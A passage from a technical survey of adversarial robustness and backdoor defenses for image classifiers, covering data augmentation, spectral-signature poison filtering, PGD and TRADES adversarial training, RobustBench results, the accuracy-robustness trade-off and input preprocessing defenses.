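| ResNet-18 (small) | 83.12% / 50.52% | 80.57% / 52.28% |
| WRN-28-10 (36 million weights) | 84.32% / 54.44% | 86.09% / 57.50% |
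| WRN-70-16 (267 million weights) | 86.02% / 57.17% | 87.25% / 60.07% |

The largest model set a record at the time for training without extra data. The two larger networks in the table gained on both measures. The small one lost 2.55 points of clean accuracy, likely because adversarial training is already hard for a small network and CutMix makes it harder.

Without any augmentation, WRN-28-10 reached a robust accuracy of 49.74%. Random crops added 4.7 points, and CutMix added another 3.1. The gain from CutMix varied by dataset. It was 2 points on a set of small photographs with many classes, but only 0.5 on house numbers, where a pasted patch may bring in a second digit.

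Mixup gained 0.9 points, less than CutMix, and worked best when one of the two pictures strongly dominated the blend. Cutout and CutMix worked best with big patches, about 20 pixels wide on a 32-pixel picture. Rebuffi and colleagues suspect that blending destroys fine local detail that a robust model needs, while pasting leaves it intact inside each patch.

The augmentation adds very little compute here, because adversarial training uses most of the total. One run of WRN-28-10 took 2.5 hours on 32 specialized processor cores.

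*Revisiting Adversarial Training under Hyperspectral Image* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) applied the same idea to aerial images that record hundreds of narrow bands of light. Adversarial training on these images tended to make models mislabel many classes as one dominant class, such as "meadows". One of the paper's two remedies adds random changes across the bands and across the image.

### Training pictures from generative models

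Adding training data also prevents robust overfitting. When Rebuffi and colleagues added 500,000 outside pictures labeled by a model, the overfitting disappeared. A defender without that many extra pictures can generate them with a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into realistic pictures. *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021) reports that adding such pictures to adversarial training raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 by 2.48 points.

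Generated pictures don't seem to help much on their own. Wang and colleagues included DiffuseMix, an augmentation based on diffusion models, in their comparison without adversarial training. It reached a robust accuracy of 3.77% under PGD, and its clean accuracy of 83.54% was the lowest of all the methods they tried on CIFAR-10. Adversarial training can use a realistic new picture to find and correct more errors, while ordinary training uses it only as another example.

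Before training, the defender has to obtain or train a generative model and use it to produce the images. The defender can then reuse those images for every later training run.

### Finding and removing poisoned examples

The spectral signatures detector from the previous section is a good example of how removal works. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, gave this procedure:

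1. Train a network on all the data, including any poison.
2. For each class, record every example's activations R(x) in a late layer, and subtract the class average R̄.
3. Find the direction v along which these activations vary most.
4. Give each example the score ((R(x) − R̄) · v)².
5. Delete the examples with the highest scores, 1.5 times as many as the defender thinks an attacker could have added.
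6. Train a new network from scratch on what is left.

Suppose a class contains nine real shirts and one patched boot labeled "shirt". Along v, each shirt's activation is at 1 and the boot's is at 11. The average is 2, so each shirt scores (1 − 2)² = 1 and the boot scores (11 − 2)² = 81.

The defender has to train a backdoored network first because the same scores don't work when computed on raw pixels. Two pictures of shirts can differ in thousands of ways, so a small trigger doesn't stand out. A network trained on the poisoned data amplifies the trigger because it predicts the label so well.

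Tran and colleagues also proved that the method succeeds when the two groups are far enough apart. Let ε be the poisoned share of the class, which must be less than half, and let σ² be the largest variance of either group in any direction. If the averages of the two groups are at least σ√(6/ε) apart, some cutoff on the distance along v misplaces less than a share ε of each group. The required distance is about 11σ with 5% poison and about 24σ with 1%, so the condition is harder to meet when the attacker uses fewer examples. They didn't try to make the constants tight, and the method may well work at smaller distances.

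The filter needs ε to be less than half. In the earlier example, one class has 5,400 untouched shirts and 6,000 patched pictures, so the average lies closer to the patched pictures. If the shirts are at 0 along v and the patched pictures are at 1, the shirts score 0.28 and the patched pictures score 0.22, so the filter deletes the shirts first.

Tran and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 by adding 250 or 500 poisoned pictures to a class of 5,000. In their main results, the attack success rate was between 74% and almost 100% before filtering. After filtering and retraining, it was within one percentage point of the rate for a network trained without poisoned pictures. In most cases the filter removed all or nearly all of the poisoned pictures. In the worst case it missed 57 of 250, but the attack success rate still fell to 2.00%.

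These triggers were simple, a single pixel or a small shape in one color. *Backdoors in Neural Models of Source Code* (2020) tried the detector on models that process computer programs and found that one direction wasn't always enough, so its version measures how far each example lies along the top ten directions together. *SCRUB-FL* (2026) still uses the basic score, but without the square, and flags examples that score far above the average. Leaving out the square is a little risky because v can point either way along its line, so the poisoned examples may get large negative scores.

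### What the filter throws away

The second training run roughly doubles the training compute. On CIFAR-10, the filter barely reduced clean accuracy. The retrained networks in the main results scored between 92.2% and 93.0%, compared with 92.67% for a network trained on clean data.

This is better than "falls" in the grid suggests, given how many valid pictures the filter deletes. The defender doesn't know which class the attacker chose, so the procedure trims every class. If the defender allows for 250 poisoned pictures, the procedure removes 375 from each of the ten classes, or 3,750 in all. At most 250 of those are poisoned, so at least 3,500 are valid, about 7% of the dataset.

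CIFAR-10 can lose these examples without much harm because each class has thousands of fairly similar pictures, but other datasets can't. The score measures how unusual an example is within its class, not whether an attacker made it. If 2% of the shirts are sleeveless and their activations lie far from the rest, the theorem above applies to them as it does to patched boots. In a class without poison, they may be the first examples removed.

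Clean accuracy would barely show the loss. If shirts are a tenth of the test set and 2% of them are sleeveless, a model that gets every sleeveless shirt wrong loses only 0.2 percentage points of accuracy. A defender who cares about rare cases, such as an uncommon disease in medical scans, needs to measure accuracy on those cases separately.

Tran and colleagues tested whether variety within a class makes the filter fail. They merged cats and dogs into a "pets" class and added backdoored cars, and the filter still removed all the cars. But cats and dogs each make up half of that class, so the experiment is only weak evidence of how the filter treats a small minority of valid examples.

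### Poisons that pass the filter

An attacker can also plan for the filter. One who knows how the defender scores examples can choose the most damaging poisons that stay below the cutoff. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018) describes attacks that defeat such filters, though their goal is to make the model worse in general rather than to plant a backdoor.

It also contains a short argument about how much harm such poison could do in principle. Suppose the attacker adds a share ε of bad examples, and the learner picks the model with the fewest errors on the mixed data. The model that does best on the clean data has an error rate at most ε higher on the mixed data, even if it gets every poisoned example wrong. The model the learner picks does at least as well on the mixed data, so it can be only slightly worse on the clean data. With 3% poison, the error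 rate on clean data rises by at most about three percentage points.

Real training gives no such assurance, because it minimizes a loss such as cross-entropy rather than the number of errors. One confidently misclassified example can have a very large loss, so a few well-chosen poisons can change the model substantially. The argument doesn't cover backdoors either, since a backdoored model can be perfectly accurate on clean data.

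Some newer attacks are hard for an outlier filter to detect. In Witches' Brew, the attacker wants the model to misclassify one particular picture, the target. The attacker uses no trigger and makes only faint changes to about 1% of the training pictures, all of which keep their correct labels. The attacker chooses these changes so that a training step that lowers the loss on the altered pictures also pushes the model toward the wrong answer on the target. Borgnia, Cherepanova and colleagues (2020) report in *Strong Data Augmentation Sanitizes Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks Without an Accuracy Tradeoff* that filters that look for unusual features fail against attacks of this kind when the model trains from scratch.

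### Augmentation against poisons

Borgnia and colleagues used data augmentation, which doesn't require finding the poison. They reasoned that a poisoned model has to bend its decision boundary around a few pictures, and that augmentation makes such bends harder to learn.

The first test used a simple backdoor on CIFAR-10, a 4-by-4-pixel patch added to pictures of the target class. The attacker patched every picture in that class in one version and 10% of them in the other.

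| | Baseline | Mixup | CutMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| All patched: attack success | 100% | 100% | 36% |
| All patched: clean accuracy | 85% | 85% | 94% |
| 10% patched: attack success | 57% | 42% | 23% |
| 10% patched: clean accuracy | 94% | 95% | 95% |

CutMix helps because it often cuts through or covers the patch. Mixup only fades the patch, and it reduces the label's weight by the same amount, so the patch still predicts the label.

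Borgnia and colleagues emphasize that CutMix raised clean accuracy by nine points, but this gain was mostly accuracy that the patched training pictures had taken away. When every training picture in a class carries the patch, the model can recognize the class by the patch alone and then fails on clean pictures of it. Failing on one class out of ten lowers accuracy by about ten points. CutMix recovered the lost accuracy by forcing the model to learn what the class looks like. With 10% of the pictures patched, there was little lost accuracy to recover, and the gain was one point.

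They then tested a basic version of Witches' Brew and an adaptive one, in which the attacker prepares the poison on a model trained with the same augmentation. They also included differentially private training, which clips the gradients and adds noise to them to limit each example's influence. An attack succeeds if the model misclassifies the target picture as the attacker intended.

| Defense | Basic attack success | Adaptive attack success | Clean accuracy |
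|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline (flips and crops) | 90% | 90% | 92.08% |
| Cutout | 60% | 81.25% | 91.64% |
| CutMix | 75% | 60% | 91.62% |
| Mixup | 45% | 72% | 91.50% |
| Mixup of four pictures | 5% | 55% | 87.45% |
| MaxUp with Cutout | 5% | 20% | 86.05% |
| Private training, more noise | 1% | 40% | 81.62% |

These numbers don't really support "Without an Accuracy Tradeoff". The three augmentations that lowered clean accuracy by less than a point still let the adaptive attack succeed at least 60% of the time. The two that nearly stopped the basic attack lowered clean accuracy by 4.6 and 6.0 points. That is still a much better tradeoff than private training, which lost more than ten points and did worse than MaxUp against the adaptive attack.

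Small differences in the table may be due to chance, since each figure is an average over 20 runs. CutMix did better against the adaptive attack than against the basic one, which is odd, because an attacker who knows the defense could still use the basic attack. Borgnia and colleagues suggest that the attacker can't predict where CutMix will cut. That would explain why adapting to the defense doesn't help the attacker much, but not why it would make the attack less effective.

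MaxUp, the most effective augmentation against the adaptive attack, is closer to a mild form of adversarial training than to a strict before-training defense. It makes several altered copies of each picture, four in this case, and trains on the one with the highest loss. That choice depends on the model's current weights, so the defender can't prepare the data in advance, and the extra copies add computation at every step.

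Augmentation also doesn't work against every backdoor. *Active Poisoning* (2024) attacked models that classify recordings of brain activity and tested several augmentations as defenses, including added noise and frequency shifts. They generally had no significant effect. One reason may be that the models trained on the original poisoned recordings as well as the altered ones, so the full trigger was still in the training data, whereas CutMix, as Borgnia and colleagues used it, replaces the original pictures. Another may be that none of these augmentations cuts out part of the recording the way CutMix cuts through a patch.

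An attacker can also plant a backdoor through the data augmentation code. *Augmentation Backdoors* (2022) explores this attack and urges developers to inspect any augmentation code they take from outside sources. The stored dataset can be entirely clean, so a filter that checks it before training would find nothing.

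## Adversarial training

Data augmentation changes the training pictures without checking which changes fool the model. Adversarial training attacks the current model at every training step and then trains it on the altered pictures. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the method its standard form, a minimum over a maximum:

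min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f(x + δ), y) ]

E is the average over the training examples. The inner maximum is the evasion problem from earlier, and the outer minimum is ordinary training, except that it lowers the loss after the attack. If a model had a very low loss even at the inner maximum, no attack within the budget could fool it. In practice, the training program can only estimate that maximum, which it does with PGD.

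### One training step

For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used pixel values from 0 to 255 and a budget of 8. One training step goes like this:

1. Take a batch of pictures and add a random change between −8 and 8 to every pixel value.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and move every value by 2 in the direction that raises the loss.
3. If a value is now more than 8 away from the original, move it back to the nearest allowed value. This is the projection that gives PGD its name.
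4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the attack has taken K = 7 steps.
5. Compute the gradient of the loss on the altered pictures, with their original labels, and update the weights once.

Suppose a pixel value is 100, so it can range from 92 to 108, and the random start puts it at 103. If the gradient stays positive, the value goes to 105, then 107, then 109, and the projection brings it back to 108. It stays there unless the gradient changes sign.

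Step 5 treats the altered pictures as fixed, even though the worst-case alterations change when the weights do. Danskin's theorem justifies this shortcut when the loss is smooth and the attack finds the exact maximum. Neither condition holds for these networks, but in the experiments the loss on altered pictures still fell steadily.

Mądry and colleagues also checked how well PGD estimates the worst-case loss. They restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several test pictures. The runs ended in many different places, but their final losses were close together, with no outliers. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that a model trained to resist PGD would resist any attack that relies on gradients.

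That conjecture has held up fairly well. Their network had a clean accuracy of 87.3% and a robust accuracy of 45.8% against 20-step PGD. The version listed on RobustBench has a robust accuracy of 44.04% against AutoAttack, which came out three years later. The robust accuracy of several other defenses from the same period fell to almost zero when Athalye and colleagues attacked them.

Adversarial training works only if the network is large enough. Some small networks that could learn the task from clean pictures gave every picture the same label after adversarial training. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues made the layers of their network ten times wider.

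### What the attack costs

Each attack step requires one forward pass through the network to compute the loss and one backward pass to compute the gradient. The weight update requires one more of each, which is all that ordinary training uses. With K attack steps per update, an epoch (one pass over the training data) therefore takes about K + 1 times as much computation as in ordinary training, or about 8 times for K = 7 and 11 times for K = 10.

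This rule slightly overstates the computation required, because the attack needs no gradient for the weights. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, count an ordinary training step as about three forward passes and an attack step as about two. Ten attack steps and a weight update then take 23 forward passes, or 7.7 times as much computation as an ordinary step. Their own training method takes 27, or nine times as much, because it also runs the clean pictures through the network.

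### Free and single-step training

One backward pass can produce the gradients for both the pixels and the weights, so using both saves compute. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (2019) does this by moving the images one attack step and updating the weights after every pass. The attack then adds little compute to training, according to *SORA* (2026).

A single attack step per batch would be weak, so the program replays each batch m times before moving on. It also divides the number of epochs by m, which keeps the total computation the same. The table gives results for a wide network on CIFAR-10. All four runs took between 13 and 14 hours.

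| Replays per batch (m) | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (PGD) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 91.45% | 33.92% |
| 4 | 87.83% | 41.15% |
| 8 | 85.96% | 46.82% |
| 10 | 83.94% | 46.31% |

More replays strengthen the attack but leave fewer passes over the data, and by m = 10 both clean and robust accuracy are falling. On RobustBench, free training has 41.47% accuracy under AutoAttack, about 2.6 points below the model of Mądry and colleagues.

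*Fast is better than free* (2020) pointed out that free training still took over ten hours on a task that ordinary training finishes in minutes. It went back to the one-step fast gradient sign method and added a random start. With K = 1, training takes about twice as much computation as usual. The resulting model has 83.34% clean accuracy and 43.21% robust accuracy on RobustBench, almost matching Mądry and colleagues' model with a much smaller network.

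### Catastrophic overfitting

Single-step adversarial training can fail suddenly. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) describes a small network trained on CIFAR-10 with the fast gradient sign method and no random start. Around epoch 20, its robust accuracy against ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% within one epoch. The training loss did not show the drop because the network was still robust to the single-step attack.

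The single-step attack follows the gradient at one point, on the assumption that the loss keeps rising in a straight line. Training can curve the loss surface so that the full step no longer fools the network, although other changes within the budget still do. This is gradient masking, but it arises by accident during training. Pan measured how closely the training attack's direction matched PGD's, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The figure fell from 0.82 to 0.00 during the collapse.

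Over 100 batches, clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80% while robust accuracy fell from 44% to 11%, so clean accuracy alone would not have revealed the loss of robustness. Even a three-step PGD test was misleading, because robust accuracy on it rose to 86%.

A random start mostly postpones the collapse. According to *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022), it moved the collapse from about epoch 20 to epoch 70. It also stops working at larger perturbation budgets. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), single-step training without a random start gave 74.72% robust accuracy under AutoAttack at a budget of 2/255. At 12/255, robust accuracy was 0% with or without a random start, although the model without one still had 80.23% clean accuracy.

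*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) found that the random start helps because it makes the total change smaller on average, and the straight-line assumption is more accurate over short distances. This also explains why a larger budget brings the collapse back. The paper rejected the earlier explanation that the random start helps by making the training attacks more varied.

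Pan studied the weights rather than the attack. Along a straight line from the running average of the weights to the collapsed weights, the training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level, while robust accuracy lost 69% to 77% of its value. Because the loss hardly changes along this line, training does almost nothing to move the weights back. The running average of the weights kept a robust accuracy of 44% to 46% throughout the collapse.

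Pan tests the model on held-out images after each epoch and, if robust accuracy has dropped too far, replaces the weights with their running average. On CIFAR-10, this reached 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack, and none of the runs collapsed, compared with half of them without the resets. On CIFAR-100, it slightly beat the multi-step method that Pan compared it with, using about half the computation. The resets weren't enough for plain single-step training, which also needed a modified loss that keeps the model's outputs on clean and attacked images close together.

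### TRADES

Mądry and colleagues train only on attacked pictures, so a defender can't say how much clean accuracy is worth. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, separated the two goals. A model fails on an attacked picture either because it already gets the clean picture wrong or because the picture is close enough to the decision boundary for the attack to push it across:

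robust error = clean error + boundary error

Their method, TRADES, has one term for each:

L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) × max over ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε of L(f(x), f(x′))

The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean picture x. The second compares the model's outputs on the clean and attacked pictures. Because the second term doesn't use the label, it can also be computed on unlabeled pictures. The attack has to start from a slightly noisy copy of x because the two outputs are identical at x itself, so the gradient there is zero.

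The weight 1/λ sets how strongly training penalizes the model for changing its output under attack. Zhang and colleagues trained a wide network on CIFAR-10 with weights of 1 and 6 and attacked each version with 20-step PGD. Raising the weight from 1 to 6 increased clean error from 11.36% to 15.08% but reduced boundary error from 39.50% to 28.31%, so robust accuracy rose by 7.5 points, to 56.61%.

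They also tried ten weights on a smaller network. The table shows four of them.

| Weight (1/λ) | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (PGD) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 3 | 83.82% | 49.67% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

The tradeoff gets worse as the weight grows. Increasing it from 3 to 5 lowers clean accuracy by 2.1 points and raises robust accuracy by only one point. With a large enough weight, the second term pushes training toward a model that gives the same answer to every input, which no attack can change. On handwritten digits, the same range of weights lowered clean accuracy by only a quarter of a point, probably because the task is so easy.

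### The best results on CIFAR-10

RobustBench ranks models by robust accuracy under AutoAttack, or under a stronger attack if one is known. The table follows its CIFAR-10 ranking at an L∞ budget of 8/255. The 2023 entry comes from *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, which trained on images generated by a diffusion model. *Robust Principles* (2023) then raised its robust accuracy slightly, to 71.07%, by modifying the network.

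| Model | Parameters | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 36 million | 94.78% | 0.00% |
| Mądry and colleagues, 2017 | 46 million | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 (budget 7.9/255) | 46 million | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| *Better Diffusion Models*, 2023 | 267 million | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024, smaller model | 79 million | 93.11% | 71.59% |
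| Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024, largest model | about 365 million | 93.68% | 73.71% |

Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that their largest model, which sorts tiny pictures into ten classes, took 1.4 × 10²¹ arithmetic operations to train. It was trained on 500 million pictures in total, drawn mostly from 300 million generated ones. Their estimate multiplies the number of parameters by the number of training pictures and by about 7,822. The result is roughly a thirtieth of their estimate for a language model with 6.7 billion parameters.

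*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) ranks a different model as the most robust, with 75.28% robust accuracy. That model adds *MeanSparse* (2024) to the already trained network of Bartoldson and colleagues. MeanSparse blocks small variations in the network's activations around their average, which also blocks the attacker's gradient. RobustBench reports that robust accuracy falls to 73.10% when the attacker replaces the blocking step with a smooth approximation, the same technique that broke thermometer encoding. This is slightly below the 73.71% that the network achieved without MeanSparse, which was therefore still the record in 2026. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) also lists the original network first.

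### How far more compute can go

Bartoldson and colleagues reached the record by working out how to divide compute between a larger model and more data. They trained networks of eight sizes on up to 100 million generated pictures and fitted a formula to the loss:

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and A, B, α, β and E are fitted constants. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data. Higher-quality generated images lower both B and E. When the images are good, the model and the dataset should grow at about the same rate.

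By this standard, the network from *Better Diffusion Models* was too large for its training compute. The 79-million-parameter model in the table used the same training compute, did almost a point better, and needs less than a third as much compute to answer a query.

However, the formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with perfect generated data. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ operations, nearly a billion times the compute of the record model. An extrapolation that far is very uncertain, but Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, also found that extra compute helps adversarial training less than it helps ordinary training.

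Part of the missing 10% may come from the test. Three members of the research team looked at the 2,629 attacked pictures that fooled the record model and often couldn't name the original class either. Assuming people would classify all the other pictures correctly, their average accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%. Bartoldson and colleagues classed 727 pictures as invalid because the attack had hidden the object or made it look like something else. Without those pictures, the model's robust accuracy is 79.49%.

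The study shows that people can sometimes notice changes made within a perturbation budget of 8/255, although its panel was only three people from the team that built the model, and they saw only the pictures that the model got wrong. A robust model is hard to fool with faint noise, so the attack has to change what the picture seems to show.

### The loss of clean accuracy

Papers on robust models usually give their clean accuracy but not what the same network would score after ordinary training. Bunzel made this comparison for nearly all of the 186 robust models on RobustBench's main lists. The average losses were:

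- 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 with an L∞ budget of 8/255;
- 3.5 points on CIFAR-10 with an L2 budget of 0.5;
- 17.5 points on CIFAR-100 with an L∞ budget of 8/255;
- 8.5 points on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, with an L∞ budget of 4/255.

About half of the comparisons use a related network because no figure was available for the exact one. With exact matches only, the average accuracy loss on CIFAR-100 falls to 14.0 points, but only ten models remain. The other averages barely change. Many of the robust models were also trained on extra data, which would probably have helped an ordinary model too, so the true accuracy loss from robust training may be larger.

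### Is the loss unavoidable?

Tsipras and colleagues argued that robustness can conflict with accuracy, even with unlimited data, and Zhang and colleagues credit them with the first theoretical demonstration. Their example uses artificial data with two labels, +1 and −1. One strong feature, which is always +1 or −1, matches the label 95% of the time. Each of the many weak features is mostly noise but correlates slightly with the label.

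Suppose there are 10,000 weak features, each with an average of 0.03 times the label and random noise with a standard deviation of 1. One weak feature is nearly useless alone, but the sum of all 10,000 has the right sign 99.9% of the time, so an ordinary classifier will rely on the sum. An attacker who can change each feature by 0.06 can move every average from 0.03 to −0.03 times the label, and the sum then has the wrong sign 99.9% of the time. The same attack can't flip the strong feature, because 0.06 is far too little to turn +1 into −1. A model that uses only the strong feature is therefore 95% accurate with or without an attack.

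Even a better model can't achieve both high clean accuracy and high robust accuracy here. After the attack, the weak features of a +1 example look just like those of an ordinary −1 example. To classify the attacked example correctly, the model has to rely on the strong feature. It will then misclassify ordinary −1 examples whose strong feature is wrong. The strong feature is right 19 times as often as it is wrong, so each percentage point of clean error allows at most 19 percentage points of robust accuracy. A model with 99% clean accuracy can therefore have at most 19% robust accuracy.

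Zhang and colleagues give a simpler example. Points lie on a line divided into segments of length ε, and the label alternates from one segment to the next. A classifier with perfect clean accuracy has zero robust accuracy, because the attacker can push any point into the next segment. A model that always predicts +1 scores 50% on both clean and robust accuracy.

These examples prove that some data force a trade-off, but they don't prove that photographs do. Another explanation is that models lose clean accuracy because they have too little data. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) use an earlier data model by Schmidt and colleagues, in which the data form two round clouds in d dimensions. One labeled example can be enough to train an accurate classifier on such data, but a robust classifier needs more. Wang, Ye and colleagues prove that unlabeled examples can close this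 gap, and that the number required grows with the square root of d.

The RobustBench results fit this reply. A network with 36 million parameters had 87.33% clean accuracy and 60.73% robust accuracy when trained with one million generated images. With 20 million images from a better generator, the same kind of network reached 92.44% and 67.31%. Its clean accuracy was then within 2.4 points of that of an ordinarily trained model, which didn't have the extra images. The training recipes also differed, so not all of the gain comes from data. Still, these results are hard to reconcile with a fixed trade-off between clean and robust accuracy.

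Another reply is that the definition of robustness is at fault. *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (2022), whose models are also on RobustBench, argues that the usual definition requires a model to give the same output throughout the allowed region, even where the right output changes. The 727 invalid pictures support this objection. If an attack makes a picture of a horse look like something else, a model that still labels it "horse" is scored as correct, even though the label no longer matches what the picture shows. The attack in the stripes example also moves a point to a place where its original label is wrong.

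The definition can't explain everything, because the weak features in the example from Tsipras and colleagues never prevent an honest observer from reading the strong one. Whether photographs contain many such features is an empirical question that the replies about data and definitions don't answer.

### Pictures near the decision boundary

Wang, Ye and colleagues look for the cause in how adversarial training treats images close to the decision boundary. They count an image as close if the model classifies it correctly but an attack can make the model misclassify it with a tenth of the usual budget. They cut the changes to these images to a tenth of the budget, or to nothing, while attacking the others at full strength. Robust accuracy hardly changed, and the smaller changes improved clean accuracy. When they weakened the attack on the other images instead, robust accuracy fell sharply.

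They conclude that full-strength attacks on pictures near the decision boundary make that boundary more complicated without adding protection. In their view, the model should distinguish an attacked picture from the original, as long as it still labels the attacked one correctly. Ordinary adversarial training teaches the model to treat all versions of a picture as the same.

One method uses weaker attacks on images near the decision boundary and adds a term to the loss. To compute this term, it makes two augmented versions of an image, attacks both and blends the results. The term trains the model to match its output on the blend to the same blend of its outputs on the two unattacked versions. This encourages the output to change smoothly as the image changes.

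The table compares the method with that of Mądry and colleagues on CIFAR-10. Robust accuracy is under AutoAttack.

| Network | Method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Standard adversarial training | 82.92% | 46.74% |
| ResNet-18 | *Robust Alignment* | 83.69% | 47.94% |
| WRN-28-10 | Standard adversarial training | 87.49% | 50.96% |
| WRN-28-10 | *Robust Alignment* | 87.54% | 51.76% |

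Both measures improve, so standard adversarial training was losing some accuracy unnecessarily. But the gains are small. Bunzel reports 93.02% clean accuracy for a ResNet-18 after ordinary training, so more than nine points of the loss remain unexplained. On CIFAR-100, the WRN-28-10 gained half a point of robust accuracy and no clean accuracy. Mishandling boundary pictures may be one cause of the loss, but it doesn't look like the main one from these results.

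Progress on this problem has generally been slow. In the same paper's comparison of recent methods on another small network, a 2025 method called RPAT beat its 2023 predecessor by 0.18 points of clean accuracy and 0.03 points of robust accuracy. Adding the ideas from *Robust Alignment* to that predecessor raised those accuracies by 0.67 and 0.93 points. Larger networks and more generated images have raised the record far more than changes to the loss have.

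### What adversarial training does not cover

The training attack uses one norm and one perturbation budget, and the protection is reliable only within them. When Mądry and colleagues tested their networks at other budgets, accuracy held up or improved at smaller ones, but on handwritten digits it dropped sharply soon after the budget passed the 0.3 used in training.

An attack that uses a different norm can produce inputs unlike any in training. With pixel values from 0 to 1, an L2 budget of 0.5 lets the attacker shift one value by 0.5, or about 128 of its 256 levels, if the others stay the same. Training with an L∞ budget of 8/255 never shifts a value by more than 8 levels. Some protection can carry over, since the digit network also resisted fairly large L2 attacks, but a defender has to test for it.

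Average robust accuracy can also hide weak classes. A model that averages 50% could score 80% on trucks and 20% on cats. The survey *Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) lists fairness among the method's four main challenges. The small networks that gave every picture the same label are an extreme case of uneven accuracy, and the aerial-image models that mistook many classes for "meadows" are a milder one. A defender who needs protection for a particular class should measure that class's robust accuracy separately.

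If the expected attack changes, the defender has to retrain the model, because the norm and budget are part of the training procedure. Changing the TRADES weight also requires retraining, so the ten settings that Zhang and colleagues compared took ten training runs. For a model like the current CIFAR-10 record holder, each new run from scratch would take 10²¹ operations.

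## Processing inputs to a trained model

A defender can process each picture before it reaches the model instead of retraining the model for each kind of attack. Because the weights don't change, this also works on a classifier bought from another company. But that classifier is usually an ordinary one with a robust accuracy near zero, so any harmful change that remains after processing will probably make it misclassify the picture.

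### JPEG compression and quantization

The simplest of these defenses apply the same calculation to every picture and produce a slightly coarser version. Quantization rounds the pixel values to a few levels. JPEG compression splits the picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, describes each block as a mixture of smooth and fine patterns, and rounds the amount of each pattern, rounding the fine ones most coarsely. Defenders hope the rounding erases adversarial noise, which is small and finely detailed.

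Suppose a defender rounds 256 pixel levels to 8, so each new level covers 32 old ones. An attacker who can change each pixel by up to 8 of the old levels lowers one from 110 to 102. Both values lie between 96 and 127, so rounding erases the change. But a pixel lowered from 100 to 92 falls into the next range, and rounding enlarges its change to 32 levels. If the pixel values are evenly spread, a quarter of them cross a boundary when lowered by 8. The average change is then a quarter of 32, or 8 levels, the same as before rounding.

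Rounding, like thermometer encoding, hides the gradient, so testers again compute it through a smooth approximation. For JPEG compression and blurring filters, they can use the unprocessed picture as the approximation. This works so well because these transformations leave a picture almost unchanged, as *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found.

### Detectors

A detector scores how suspicious a query looks and rejects it if the score is above a threshold. Feature squeezing, for example, compares the model's predictions for an image and for a quantized or blurred copy. If the model gives "boot" a probability of 90% on the image and 30% on the copy, its prediction probably depended on fine details, so the detector rejects the image. Filters that screen prompts to chatbots work on the same principle.

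False alarms are a problem when attacks are rare. Suppose 100 of 100,000 queries are attacks, and a detector catches 90% of them but refuses 5% of ordinary queries. It then refuses 90 attacks and 4,995 ordinary queries, so 98% of its refusals are mistakes. Raising the detection threshold reduces false alarms but lets more attacks through.

An attacker who knows the detector can look for an image that both fools the classifier and stays under the detector's threshold. This is harder than fooling the classifier alone, but it often succeeds. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten published detection methods in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*.

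### Reconstruction by an autoencoder

MagNet, which different schemes put in different stages, as noted earlier, reconstructs the input image. It relies on what Serban and colleagues call the manifold assumption, that most combinations of pixel values are meaningless and real images lie on surfaces with far fewer dimensions than there are pixels. MagNet uses an autoencoder, which compresses an image into a short code and expands it again. An autoencoder trained only on clean images should reproduce those well and pull anything else back toward them.

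MagNet reconstructs each input picture and rejects the input if the reconstruction differs too much from it. Otherwise, it passes the reconstruction to the classifier in place of the original. This should catch large changes to the picture and repair small ones.

Carlini and Wagner reported in 2017 that MagNet was not robust. *Improving White-box Robustness of Pre-processing Defenses via Joint Adversarial Training* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2021) cites that result as evidence that pre-processing defenses become much weaker when the attacker has full access to them. An autoencoder followed by a classifier is a longer neural network, so an attacker with this access can compute gradients through all of it.

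A good autoencoder may also reproduce the attack. In *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022) put several generative models in front of a classifier that checks photographs of faces for eyeglasses. With a variational autoencoder, which learns a range of codes for each picture, clean accuracy was 99.43% and robust accuracy was 0%. One method that redrew the face using an image generator had a lower clean accuracy of 93.95% but a robust accuracy of 75.00%. Perhaps it copied less of the original picture, and so less of the attack. The test used approximate gradients, so a better attack might lower the 75% figure.

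### Training the preprocessor against attacks

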